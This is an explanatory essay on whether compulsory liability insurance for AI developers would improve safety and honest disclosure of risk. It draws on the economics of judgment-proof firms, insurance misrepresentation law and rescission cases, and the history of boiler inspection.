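# Compulsory liability insurance and honest disclosure of risk by AI developers

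## How liability insurance works and what a legal duty to insure adds

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays the damages that a person or firm owes to people it has harmed. An insurance mandate is a law that forbids an activity without a stated amount of this cover. Most American states have one for driving, and Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, writes that it is difficult to practise law, medicine or engineering without a policy. Some scholars, advocates and insurers now want a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to insure against catastrophic harm.

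Compulsory liability insurance for AI developers aims to compensate victims and to encourage honest disclosure of risk. An insurer with a few billion dollars at stake has a reason to ask how dangerous a model is, and the answers affect the developer's premium. This might make developers more truthful, or only more careful about what they write down. The outcome depends on the economics of accidents, which scholars worked out with drivers, factories and power plants in mind.

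### What an insurer sells, and how it limits its losses

The buyer pays the insurer a premium, usually every year. In return, the insurer pays what the buyer owes after a lawsuit or settlement, up to the policy limit. The buyer pays anything above that limit. Under ordinary policies, the insurer also conducts the defence and decides whether to settle, while large companies often conduct their own defence and give the insurer a strong say over settlement (Baker and Swedloff, 2013, *Regulation by Liability Insurance*).

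An insurer bases a premium on the expected payout, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. If a workshop has a 1-in-100 chance each year of owing $1 million, the expected payout is $10,000, and the insurer adds something for its costs and profit. The hard part is estimating the chance, which insurers do as part of underwriting, the work of examining an applicant, deciding whether to cover it, and setting the price and conditions. Past claims help much more with car crashes than with a rare or new danger, where the insurer has to rely on what it can learn about the particular applicant.

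The applicant usually knows more about itself than the insurer does. If an insurer cannot tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one, it has to charge both the same premium. That premium is a good deal for the careless plant, but the careful one may decide to go without insurance. The remaining customers are riskier than average, so the insurer has to raise the premium, which drives out more of the careful plants. Economists call this adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after both sides have signed, when a firm takes less care because someone else bears the loss.

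Insurers have some fairly standard ways of dealing with both problems. They send applicants long forms and sometimes visit them. Insurers of pollution risks send engineers to look at how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. Insurers charge less to applicants who can show that they take precautions. A deductible makes the policyholder bear the first part of any loss, and coinsurance makes it bear a share of the whole. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, and Baker and Swedloff note that most general liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. The insurer can also make cover conditional on a safety measure, or refuse to sell it at all. Finally, it can give safety advice, which Baker and Swedloff consider more credible than a consultant's because the insurer pays for an accident whether or not its advice was good, while the consultant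 pays only if someone proves negligence.

Much of this depends on the applicant's own statements. If the insurer later discovers an important falsehood in them, it may be able to cancel the contract from the start (called rescission) and refuse to pay the claim.

### Insurers as private regulators

With these tools, an insurer begins to resemble a safety agency. It sets standards, inspects, charges more for bad conduct and can shut a firm out. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers already replace or supplement government in this way, and sometimes do it better because they have better information and face competition. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers. Once it has collected the premium, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident it prevents.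 In the shorter version that the Cato Institute published, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that an agency has to decide whether to require a given safety measure of everybody, while an insurer can charge more to firms that go without it and let each firm choose.

They do not think insurers are always the better regulators, and sceptics have a long list of cases, many from cyber insurance, in which insurers did little to make anyone safer. One reason for doubt is that a liability insurance contract makes the insurer pay when its customer owes damages, not whenever the customer does harm. Good lawyers can therefore reduce the insurer's losses without reducing the harm.

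Liability cover also creates moral hazard by weakening a firm's incentive to take care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers' efforts to reduce risk do more than offset this effect, and calls any surplus a net regulatory effect. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI, argues that a surplus is possible only where firms had poor incentives before they were insured. If a firm would have taken the right amount of care without insurance, an insurer has nothing to improve. The case for a mandate therefore depends on some prior fault in the firm's incentives, and the most studied cause of such a fault is a shortage of money.

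### The firm that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) applies the term to anyone, however wealthy, whose assets are worth less than the harm they could cause. Its running example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A court can take no more than the $100 million, so once losses exceed that amount, a disaster ten times worse costs the utility nothing extra.

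In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), though each further dollar lowers it by less. If an accident would do harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which means spending until the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets *y* smaller than *h*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It takes too little care, and also enters activities it ought to stay out of, because it expects to pay for less harm than it expects to cause.

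In an example with invented numbers, an accident would cost $10 billion, and the firm has $1 billion. The chance of the accident is 2% a year, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut it to 1%. The precaution would save society an expected $100 million a year (1% of $10 billion), which is twice its price. It would save the firm only $10 million a year (1% of the $1 billion it could lose), so the firm does not take it.

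Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a firm a stronger incentive to take care. A firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution eliminates its whole expected liability instead of part of it. This is still not enough in the illustration, where the whole expected liability is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, and the precaution costs $50 million.

Insurance is made compulsory because the firm would not buy full cover voluntarily. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, as Shavell assumes, full cover would cost this firm 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year, but would relieve it of an expected loss of only $20 million. The other nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell finds that a firm indifferent to risk never buys such cover, and that a risk-averse firm buys it only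 if its assets exceed a critical level.

### What changes when the law requires cover

If the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution and prices accordingly, the precaution lowers the premium by 1% of the policy limit. It also lowers the expected loss of the firm's own assets by 1% of those assets. The firm therefore gains 1% of the sum of the limit and its assets, with that sum capped at the full $10 billion of harm. If the insurer cannot see the precaution, taking it does not lower the premium.

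| Cover the law requires | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it, if the insurer can see it | Firm's yearly gain from the precaution, if the insurer can see it | Firm's yearly gain, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| $4 billion | $80 million | $40 million | $50 million | $10 million |
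| $10 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |

With the gains rounded to the nearest $10 million, a $2 billion mandate is too small to change the firm's decision, and a $4 billion mandate is just enough. (Strictly, the figure is nearer $4.1 billion, because the firm pays the premium out of its own $1 billion and so has slightly less left to lose.) Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, avoids this complication by studying the rule used in most of the statutes he examined, which requires a firm's cover and remaining assets together to reach a set total. A firm under such a rule behaves as though it had the whole total at stake, and in the illustration the total needed to change its decision is $5 billion.

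A coverage limit that is large by insurance industry standards can therefore have no effect on safety if it is small relative to the harm. Victims would benefit from receiving $2 billion more than before, but the developer would still not take the precaution.

In the last column of the table, partial cover preserves most of the original $10 million incentive, because a $10 billion accident would still ruin the firm. Full cover removes that incentive, because the firm loses nothing in an accident and taking care doesn't lower its premium. The $10 billion policy is therefore the best in the table if the underwriter can observe the firm's care, and the worst if it can't. In 1986, Shavell proved the general result that compulsory full cover leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and no care at all if they can't.

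According to Shavell, an insurer can easily check that a firm has installed a safety device, but checking how people behave is harder. He doubts, for example, that an insurer could tell how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. He imagines a utility worth $200 million that the law requires to carry a $1 billion policy. With that much coverage, the utility might skip extra inspections or better training that would not affect its premium. Without the policy, it might pay for both because its own $200 million would be at risk. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence.

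An insurer that can't tell how careful a firm is can still do some good by charging for the amount of dangerous activity. If the firm in the illustration expected to earn $100 million a year from its activity before accident costs, it would go ahead uninsured, facing an expected bill of $20 million. A $200 million premium would stop it, and rightly, since even with the precaution the activity costs society $150 million a year in care and expected harm. Trout (2026) relies on this effect in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* when he argues that crude premiums, based on things like company size and the scale of deployment, could still slow a race among AI developers. That seems right, but such a premium gives a developer no reason to run a safety test or be honest about the result.

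### Other ways to the same end

The law could instead require the firm to own enough to pay. This asset requirement does not weaken the firm's incentive to take care, and Shavell's 2005 paper shows that it can do better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe precautions. But it keeps out firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to do, $200 million a year in the illustration, but could not set aside $10 billion. When insurers can observe precautions, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement in his model.

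That result depends on Shavell's assumption that insurers may be able to observe a firm's care while the state cannot, perhaps because insurers have more expertise. If a regulator could also observe the precaution, it could order the firm to take it, though the firm might still do too much of the activity because it would not be charged for the harm that remains. Anyone who prefers an insurance mandate to direct regulation on safety grounds is therefore relying, at least in part, on underwriters to notice things that inspectors would miss.

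The case for a mandate also depends on who gets hurt. If the victims are the firm's own customers and understand the danger, they will pay less for a dangerous product, and Shavell thinks that financial requirements then tend to do more harm than good. People who never dealt with the firm can't respond by paying it less, so the case for a mandate is strongest for accidents that harm them.

### Two tests outside the model

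In something close to an experiment, Texas began in 2001 to require oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially and that those firms produced less. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's short account of the study, reports that small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect while large drillers' violations hardly changed, as one would expect if the small firms had been counting on bankruptcy to limit their liability. Some of the improvement came from better practice and some from insurers pricing out bad operators, since many small drillers cut production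 and those with the worst records left the market.

For cars, however, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that insurance led to more traffic deaths. Their paper, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all fifty American states and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, suggests this happens because drivers who face smaller consequences may go a little faster, drink before driving, or drive more.

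The two results plausibly fit Shavell's two cases. A driller's safety history is on file, whereas a car insurer in those decades could look up past crashes but could not observe how people drove. However, drillers and motorists differ in plenty of other ways, and neither result isolates the effect of what the insurer knew. Together they are enough to rule out that compulsory cover reliably makes people either careful or careless.

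### The price of a false answer

In Shavell's model, insurers either can observe whether a firm takes a precaution or they can't. Real insurers mostly begin by asking the firm, which can lie. In the earlier illustration with $4 billion of cover, taking the precaution costs $50 million and saves $40 million on the premium. Until someone checks, a firm that falsely claims to have taken it gets the same saving without spending the $50 million, so a discount meant to reward care rewards the claim of care just as well.

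The threat of cancelling the policy after an accident would do little to deter this firm from lying. A $10 billion loss bankrupts it with or without the $4 billion, so cancelling the cover mainly hurts the victims. Even with full cover, where lying would put the firm's own assets at risk again, the lie saves it $100 million a year in premiums and adds an expected loss of only about $20 million. A firm that is judgment-proof towards its victims is largely judgment-proof towards its insurer too. Such a firm's disclosures therefore have to be checked before an accident, or lying has to carry a penalty other than losing the policy.

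A mandate therefore improves care only as far as insurers learn the truth about the firm, and the dollar amount of required coverage is a poor guide to whether they will. For boilers, reactors, tankers or AI models, the effect depends on what the insurer learns about the firm, how it checks that information, and what the firm loses if it lies. It also matters who else gets the information, because a danger that an underwriter finds but keeps confidential may change one firm's premium without ever becoming known to a regulator or the people at risk.

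## A cyber policy undone by a false answer: how the law punishes misstatements to insurers

In March 2022 the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, signed an application for cyber insurance and a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, on top of a password. In December 2020 hackers had used an administrator's username and password in a ransomware attack on ICS. When it applied, ICS told the insurer, Travelers, about the attack and said it had since improved its security. By Travelers' account, which the law firm Reed Smith (2022) summarises, ICS stated that employees and outside parties needed the second proof to open email, connect remotely, or reach servers and other network equipment. Travelers sold ICS a $1 million policy that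 took effect on 4 April.

Attackers struck again in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on the server the attackers hit. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the policy and declare that it owed ICS no payment or legal defence for any claim. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth, and describes the suit as possibly one of the first of its kind.

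No judge decided whether ICS had answered falsely. On 26 August, about seven weeks after Travelers sued, the two sides filed an agreement that the policy was void from its inception and that each would pay its own costs, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The president who had signed the application also signed this agreement. ICS may have misread the form, or may have decided that a $1 million policy was not worth a long lawsuit. Either way, Travelers relied on a signature in March and looked at the systems only after the attack, although a login setting is easy to check.

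The agreement left no cover for "any person or entity", so if the attack had harmed ICS's customers, they could not have turned to Travelers either. (Some compulsory schemes, including the one for oil tankers, stop an insurer from using its customer's falsehood against victims.)

### Answering questions and volunteering facts

In most commercial bargains, each side may keep quiet about what the other fails to ask. Insurance has had a stricter rule since *Carter v Boehm* (1766). Carter was the governor of Fort Marlborough, a British East India Company post on Sumatra, and bought insurance against a foreign enemy taking the fort. He knew that the fort could hold off local attackers but not a European force, and that the French were likely to come. The French captured the fort, and Boehm, the insurer, refused to pay. The judge, Lord Mansfield, reasoned that usually only the applicant knows the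 facts that determine the chance of a loss, so the applicant must disclose them. Lawyers call this the duty of utmost good faith, or *uberrima fides*.

Carter still won, because the state of the war was public knowledge and Boehm had sold the policy without asking about the fort. Mansfield held that an applicant need not tell an insurer what the insurer already knows, ought to know, or has chosen not to hear about. He also applied the duty to insurers, so an insurer who covers a voyage knowing that the ship has already arrived must return the premium.

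Modern legislatures have kept Mansfield's rule to different degrees. In the United Kingdom, the *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. Illinois protects insurers less. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, a misstatement can defeat a policy only if it appears in the policy or the written application, so the wording of the form is very important. California is closer to Mansfield's rule. Applicants there must disclose all known facts that are material or that they believe to be material, according to *State by State Rescission Standards*, a survey of the rules as of 2013 by the law firm Cozen O'Connor.

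Suppose an insurer asks an AI developer whether its model passed a certain safety test in January. The developer says yes but doesn't mention that the model failed a harder version in February. The answer is accurate, so an Illinois insurer would probably have little basis for a complaint unless its form also asked about later tests. A British or Californian insurer could argue that the developer should have disclosed the February failure without being asked.

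### Which falsehoods count

A falsehood affects the contract only if it is material. In Britain, a fact is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk and on what terms. Under the Act, the insurer must also show that it would itself have refused the contract or offered different terms if the applicant had made a fair presentation. Most American states have similar tests. In California, materiality depends on the statement's likely influence on the insurer, regardless of what happens later.

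Even a large difference in premium may not make an omission material. The law firm Traub Lieberman describes an Illinois dispute over a driver who left a Ford off an application for car insurance. Including the Ford would have raised the premium by 35%, but the appellate court held that this alone was not enough, because the insurer had offered no evidence that the Ford increased its risk. Travelers was in a stronger position, since most cyber insurers by then refused to cover firms without multi-factor authentication.

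States disagree more about whether the applicant must have intended to deceive. In Illinois, an insurer can rescind by proving either that the applicant intended to deceive or that the false statement was material. In an opinion published on FindLaw, a federal appeals court read the Illinois statute to mean that even an innocent misstatement can void a policy. The case involved a life insurance customer who had not disclosed a cancer diagnosis. Georgia insurers need not show that the applicant knew the statement was false. Other states require proof of intent to deceive, sometimes by clear and convincing evidence, which Miller Nash's *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)* calls notoriously difficult.

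Jurisdictions also disagree about whether the falsehood must have contributed to the loss. In *Henwood v. Prudential* (1967), a woman who had seen a psychiatrist as a teenager denied on her life insurance application that she had ever had a nervous or mental disorder. She died in an unrelated car accident, and the court voided the policy anyway. Georgia follows the same approach. For policies covered by its statute, Kansas lets a false answer block payment only if the falsehood contributed to the loss. Under a rule like Kansas's, an AI developer that hid its model's hacking ability could keep its cover for an accident involving biology. That seems fair to a firm that made one mistake on a long form, but it weakens the penalty for lying.

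### The British scale of penalties

The *Insurance Act 2015* distinguishes between applicants who lie and those who make mistakes, whereas full rescission treats them alike. Under the Act, an insurer can cancel the contract, refuse all claims and keep the premium if it proves that the applicant knew it was breaching its duty or did not care.

For any other breach, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with a fair presentation. If it would have refused the risk, it can cancel the contract but must return the premium. If it would have added an exclusion, it can treat the policy as if it included that exclusion. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion. In an example from the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000 can reduce the claim by a third.

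Travelers said it would not have sold ICS the policy at all. If so, under British law ICS would have lost its cover even for an honest mistake. If Travelers would have insured the company at twice the price, ICS would have been paid half its claim after an honest mistake.

### When a false answer pays

These penalties fail to deter a firm that cares only about expected cost from lying when *S* > *p* × *d* × *L*. Here *S* is the premium that a false answer saves, *p* is the true chance of a loss during the policy, *d* is the chance that the insurer discovers and proves the falsehood after a loss, and *L* is the cover that the firm then forfeits.

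If a firm has an 8% chance of a loss that would use up a $100 million policy, an insurer that charges exactly its expected payout will charge $8 million. If the firm persuades the insurer that the chance is 2%, it pays $2 million and saves $6 million. When detection is certain, the lie costs the firm an expected $8 million in lost cover (8% of $100 million), which is more than it saves. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected cost falls to $4 million, and the firm does better by lying. It breaks even when the chance of detection is 75%.

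With premiums set this way, the chance of detection at which lying breaks even is one minus the ratio of the claimed risk to the true risk. The policy limit doesn't affect this figure, because a larger policy raises the saving and the penalty in the same proportion. A law that doubled the amount of compulsory cover would therefore not make this firm more honest. Deterring a larger understatement requires a higher chance of detection. A firm that admits to only a tenth of its true risk gains unless the insurer catches it at least 90% of the time.

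The legal rule changes what the firm forfeits. *Optimal Rules of Negligent Misrepresentation in Insurance Contract Law* (Lando, 2016) compares the main rules for careless misstatements using a life insurance example. The table applies these rules to the firm above, which saves $6 million by answering falsely.

| What happens once the insurer proves the falsehood | What the firm collects after a $100 million loss | Expected cost of the false answer if detection is certain | Expected cost at even odds |
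|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer rescinds and keeps the premium | nothing | $8 million | $4 million |
| Insurer rescinds and returns the premium | $2 million | $7.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Insurer refuses only losses that the hidden danger caused | nothing or $100 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Insurer cuts the claim in proportion to the premium paid | $25 million | $6 million | $3 million |
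| Insurer deducts the unpaid premium | $94 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Insurer pays in full, the German rule for ordinary carelessness | $100 million | nothing | nothing |

The two forms of rescission are the only remedies that cost the firm more than it saved by lying, and they do so only if detection is likely enough. Even when detection is certain, a proportionate cut only takes back the saving, though a risk-averse firm would still rather be honest and keep its full cover. Britain reserves the proportionate cut for breaches that were neither deliberate nor reckless, so a deliberate liar should face the remedy in the first row, but one who can pass for careless may get the remedy in the fourth.

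### Checking after the claim

Travelers could have inspected ICS before selling the policy, but waiting until a customer makes a claim is cheaper, and economists have found some merit in it. If 8 customers in 100 make a claim, an insurer that investigates only claimants does 8 investigations instead of 100.

In *Adverse Selection and Insurance with Uberrima Fides*, Dixit (1999) added this practice to the standard model of adverse selection, in which insurers sort applicants by offering a cheap policy with a large deductible. Risky applicants avoid it because they would pay the deductible more often. Safe applicants take it but get less cover than they want. The threat of rescission also deters risky applicants from posing as safe, so insurers can offer safe applicants fuller cover. As Lando recounts, Dixit showed that strict rescission can leave some customers better off and none worse off.

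Dixit assumed that applicants know their own risk. Dixit and Picard (2002), in *On the Role of Good Faith in Insurance Contracting*, studied applicants who have only an imperfect signal of their risk and may honestly call themselves safe when they are not. Strict rescission is still best in their model if the signal is seldom wrong. They also found that if proving whether a misstatement was honest would cost each side the same, the insurer should bear the burden of proof, because the customer cannot insure against the cost of proving its innocence. The British Act also puts this burden on the insurer.

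Lando, building on their work, finds that the best penalty depends on the cost of checking. If checks are cheap, insurers should check often and the law should punish mildly. A mild penalty moves money from the customer to the insurer, and competition then turns that money into lower premiums, while a harsh penalty also inflicts a ruinous loss on people who made mistakes. If checks are expensive, insurers have to check rarely, and the penalty must be harsh to deter anyone. This scheme is hard to apply to an AI developer, which knows little about its own risk, favouring a mild penalty, but whose answers are probably expensive to check, favouring a harsh one.

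All of this assumes that the insurer keeps its promise to check. *Costly risk verification without commitment in competitive insurance markets* (Picard, 2009) drops that assumption. If every customer told the truth, investigations would find nothing and insurers would stop paying for them, so customers could again gain by lying. Lando describes the likely result as a market in which some customers lie and insurers check some claims. But an insurer facing a claim for hundreds of millions has a strong reason to investigate. *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (Simpson Thacher, 2025) reports a recent Illinois case in which Call One sued its insurer, Berkley, for refusing to pay for a settlement. Berkley responded by seeking rescission over misstatements in a renewal application, and won.

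### Catastrophe cover

An insurer that receives a claim for an AI catastrophe will certainly investigate, but it may not be able to prove that the developer's statement was false when it was signed. The proof would have to come largely from the developer's own test records and messages, so a developer that wanted to keep *d* low would have a reason not to record its worst results.

The other terms of the formula are a bigger problem. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of a loss that would use up a $1 billion policy, and tells the insurer that the chance is a quarter of that. The lie adds an expected cost of at most $1 million a year. If premiums equalled expected payouts, the lie would save only $750,000 a year, so certain detection would deter it. But insurers tend to charge well above the expected payout for rare and poorly understood losses, because they must hold capital against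 them. If the premium is five times the expected payout, the lie saves $3.75 million a year, which is more than its expected cost even if detection is certain.

A firm that buys such cover voluntarily must value it at five or more times the expected payout, and would presumably hate to lose it. A mandate brings in firms that buy cover only because the law requires it. These firms may value it less, so the threat of rescission would frighten them less.

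When losses are rare, an executive who lies on the form may also escape the consequences. If the chance of a loss is 0.1% a year, there is a 99% chance that ten years pass without one, and by then the executive may well have left.

Finally, rescission costs a judgment-proof firm no more than its own assets, however large *L* is. If the firm with the $100 million policy had only $20 million in assets, its expected loss from rescission would be $1.6 million (8% of $20 million) even if detection were certain, compared with a saving of $6 million. A very wealthy developer has much more to lose, at least from accidents that it could survive.

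### Vague questions, honest mistakes and executives who do not know

An insurer that catches a wrong answer may still lose in court if its question was unclear or asked for a judgment. In a New York case that Miller Nash describes, an application asked for "any uncorrected fire code violations", a fragment with no verb. Five witnesses understood it in five different ways, and the insurer lost its bid to rescind. In another case, a law firm was asked whether it knew of circumstances that might lead to a claim, and did not mention that a client had recently dismissed it for being unresponsive. A federal appeals court, applying Arizona law, held that the form had asked for a judgment and that poor judgment is not fraud. An AI developer that wrongly answered "no" to "Are you aware of any serious safety problem with your models?" could raise the same defence.

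Rescinding policies over honest mistakes raises problems of both fairness and insurer incentives. *Against Insurance Rescission* (Barnes 2010) argues that it overcompensates insurers, who refuse to pay customers who have losses but keep the premiums of similar customers who never claim. Suppose 100 firms make the same innocent mistake and each pays a premium of $2 million instead of $8 million. In an average year, eight of them suffer a $100 million loss. The insurer rescinds those eight policies and returns $16 million in premiums, but keeps $184 million from the other 92 firms, which it would also have refused to pay had they claimed.

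An insurer in that position does better by not looking closely before it sells. Insurance lawyers call it "postclaims underwriting" when an insurer leaves the examination until someone claims, and California forbids this in health insurance. In the nineteenth century, life insurance customers objected to insurers who treated trivial errors as material. One American company responded with a clause that gave up its right to contest a policy after a set period, and such clauses are now common. A clause like this would suit an AI developer well, but it would also remove much of the developer's reason to answer carefully.

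In a large company, the person who signs the form may not know what the engineers know. British law treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The company also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, including information held elsewhere in the company. A manager who suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. A developer therefore could not escape the duty of disclosure by keeping its chief executive away from the test results. Doing so might still reduce the penalty, since the full penalty requires the insurer to prove that the company knew of the breach or did not care, and an engineer's unread report could look like carelessness.

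Some American rules are harsher. Hinshaw's *Misrepresentation in Renewal Application Voids Professional Liability Policy* describes an Illinois law firm whose policy was voided because one partner concealed a client's complaint on a renewal application, even though the other partner reported the matter to the insurer as soon as he learned of it. Companies can protect themselves with a severability clause, which preserves cover for people who had no part in the misstatement.

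Applicants can also qualify their answers. A Virginia clinic answered "no" when an insurer asked whether any employee had been the subject of a disciplinary investigation. The clinic knew that state regulators had looked into whether one employee was practising without a licence, though it denied knowing the details. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the unqualified "no" justified rescinding the policy, and distinguished it from an answer given to the best of the clinic's knowledge. In Florida, an insurer that asks only for answers based on an applicant's "knowledge and belief" cannot rescind over an honest error.

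The wording therefore affects how carefully a company checks its answers. If an executive has to give an unqualified answer and a mistake could void the policy, the executive has good reason to ask the engineers first. If the executive only has to believe the answer, there is nothing to gain by asking them, and they might say it is wrong.

### What would count as a material falsehood about a model

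None of these cases involved an AI model, but the courts' legal tests apply fairly directly to one. Suppose an application asks whether a named version of the model broke into a simulated company network without human help, after testers had removed its safeguards, in any test before the application was signed. The developer answers no, but an internal report from three weeks earlier records that the model did so in four of ten attempts.

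That answer is an unusually clear misrepresentation, because it concerns a past event, names the model and the conditions, and is contradicted by a dated document. To show that it was material, the insurer would also need evidence that a yes would have changed its decision. The best evidence would be an underwriting rule, written before the sale, that called for a refusal, an exclusion or a higher price after such a result. Given the Illinois case about the Ford, the insurer would be wise to have evidence that models with this ability are more likely to cause losses. Cyber insurers could point to common practice on multi-factor authentication, but an insurer of AI developers would struggle to find a practice as settled.

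Insurers would find softer statements much harder to challenge. "Our model poses little risk of catastrophic misuse" is a statement of belief, which under the British Act only has to be made in good faith. "Our tests found no dangerous capabilities" may be literally true because the tests were weak. A developer that ran six tests and reported the best two has made no false statement about those two, though it may have breached a duty to volunteer the rest. Insurers who want enforceable answers would have to ask for all the results and the methods behind them.

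They would also have to deal with models that change during the policy. The British duty of disclosure applies before a contract begins, and again when the parties renew or vary it. A developer that answers every question truthfully in January and trains a far more capable model in June has not breached that duty, unless the policy requires it to report the new results. California law goes somewhat further and lets an insurer rescind over a promise about the future from the moment it proves false.

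## Steam boilers and fuel tanks: insurers as inspectors, and whether accidents fell

Travelers accepted ICS's description of its own login settings and examined the company's systems only after an attack. Since the nineteenth century, boiler insurers have inspected boilers without waiting for an accident. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (1871) includes a letter from one of the Connecticut company's inspectors, who opened a boiler and found sediment eight inches deep at the back, packed so hard that he had to break it up with a hammer and chisel. The engineer in charge had said he cleaned the boilers only three days before, and had objected to another examination. The inspector adds that many owners trusted their engineers completely in such matters. Such an owner could have given an insurer a false answer in good faith.

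### How insurers came to inspect boilers

By the 1850s thousands of steam boilers were running in the United States, and few people understood why they burst. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* reports about 90 explosions a year in that decade. Most people regarded the explosions as acts of God, and factory owners assumed that they would occasionally lose a boiler and one or two workers. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people.

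In England, an association in Manchester already inspected boilers but paid nothing when one exploded. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper, suggests that this lack of cover may have led to the founding in 1859 of the first company to combine inspection with insurance. Because such a company had to pay for explosions, it had a financial reason to inspect carefully. The Hartford company, now called HSB, followed in 1866. Its founders had debated the idea in a local discussion group, the Polytechnic Club. By HSB's account, they wanted inspections mainly for safety, and saw the insurance as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection would be good.

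By April 1869 the company had 2,500 boilers under its care. It told Scientific American, in *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, that its inspectors had found many serious defects, and that it insured no boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. When one boiler, in Providence, suffered slight damage that month, the company sent an inspector at once and paid for the repairs.

Boiler policies mostly cover damage to the owner's own property, so an insurer can limit its losses more by making sure boilers are sound than by hiring good lawyers. HSB still inspects on a large scale and says it has more than 1,200 engineers and inspectors, roughly half its staff.

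### How a state relies on an insurer's inspector

Boilers kept exploding despite private inspection. In 1905 one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, blew up and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote rules for how manufacturers must build boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915. In 1919 state officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which sets standards for inspectors across the country.

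When a manufacturer registers a new boiler with the National Board, the registration indicates that the manufacturer built it to the ASME code and that an inspector commissioned by the board examined it. The board gives each registered boiler a number that anyone can later use to look up its design and construction.

According to Boiler Connection's *What the National Board Is*, inspectors work for insurers, for states or independently, and all hold a commission from the National Board, which employs none itself. An insurer's inspector therefore has the same qualification as a state's. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Board Inservice Inspector Commission*, candidates need more than two years of education or training after high school and more than two years of work experience, and must pass an exam. Inspectors must renew the commission every year through continuing education.

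*UFC 3-430-07*, a guide for American military facilities, tells readers to expect an independent evaluation from a boiler inspector, even one who works for their insurer. According to the guide, the inspector examines the boiler, reads its log and the records of maintenance and water treatment, asks about repairs since the last visit, and checks those repairs against the National Board's code. The inspector then discusses any defects with the owner.

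The National Board's *Pressure Vessel — Report of Inspection* (2025), which Arizona posts on its website, is a standard form on which the inspector records open violations, pressure tests, adverse conditions and what the owner must do about them. The inspector also names the person to whom they explained those requirements, which makes it harder for the owner to claim later not to have been told. The inspector signs the form as "a true report of my inspection" and adds a commission number and the name of their employer. A licensed outsider therefore vouches for the facts, whereas on an insurance application the owner does.

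State boiler laws govern what happens to an insurer's inspection report, and Washington State's law is fairly typical. At an insurer's request, the state's chief inspector commissions the insurer's employees as "special inspectors". The state does not pay them, and they lose the commission if they leave the insurer. The insurer files their reports with the chief inspector, and the state issues the certificate that the owner needs to run the boiler. The owner pays for the inspection through the premium and does not owe the state's inspection fee.

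A special inspector, though privately employed, can suspend the state certificate of an insured boiler that the inspector finds dangerous. The chief inspector can do the same to any boiler, whatever the insurer has reported, and an owner who objects can appeal to a state board. If the insurer stops covering the boiler, a certificate based on its report becomes invalid, and the insurer must tell the state when it cancels cover because of unsafe conditions. The owner can then look for another insurer or have a state inspector examine the boiler, because the law requires a certificate but not insurance.

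So the state relies on what the insurer finds but doesn't treat the insurer's willingness to sell a policy as proof of safety. It also hears about dangers that an ordinary underwriter could keep confidential. The state's power to overrule the insurer is useful because the insurer's losses differ from the public's. A small boiler that explodes under a crowded school might destroy little property and kill many people, so a property insurer has less reason to worry about it than the state does.

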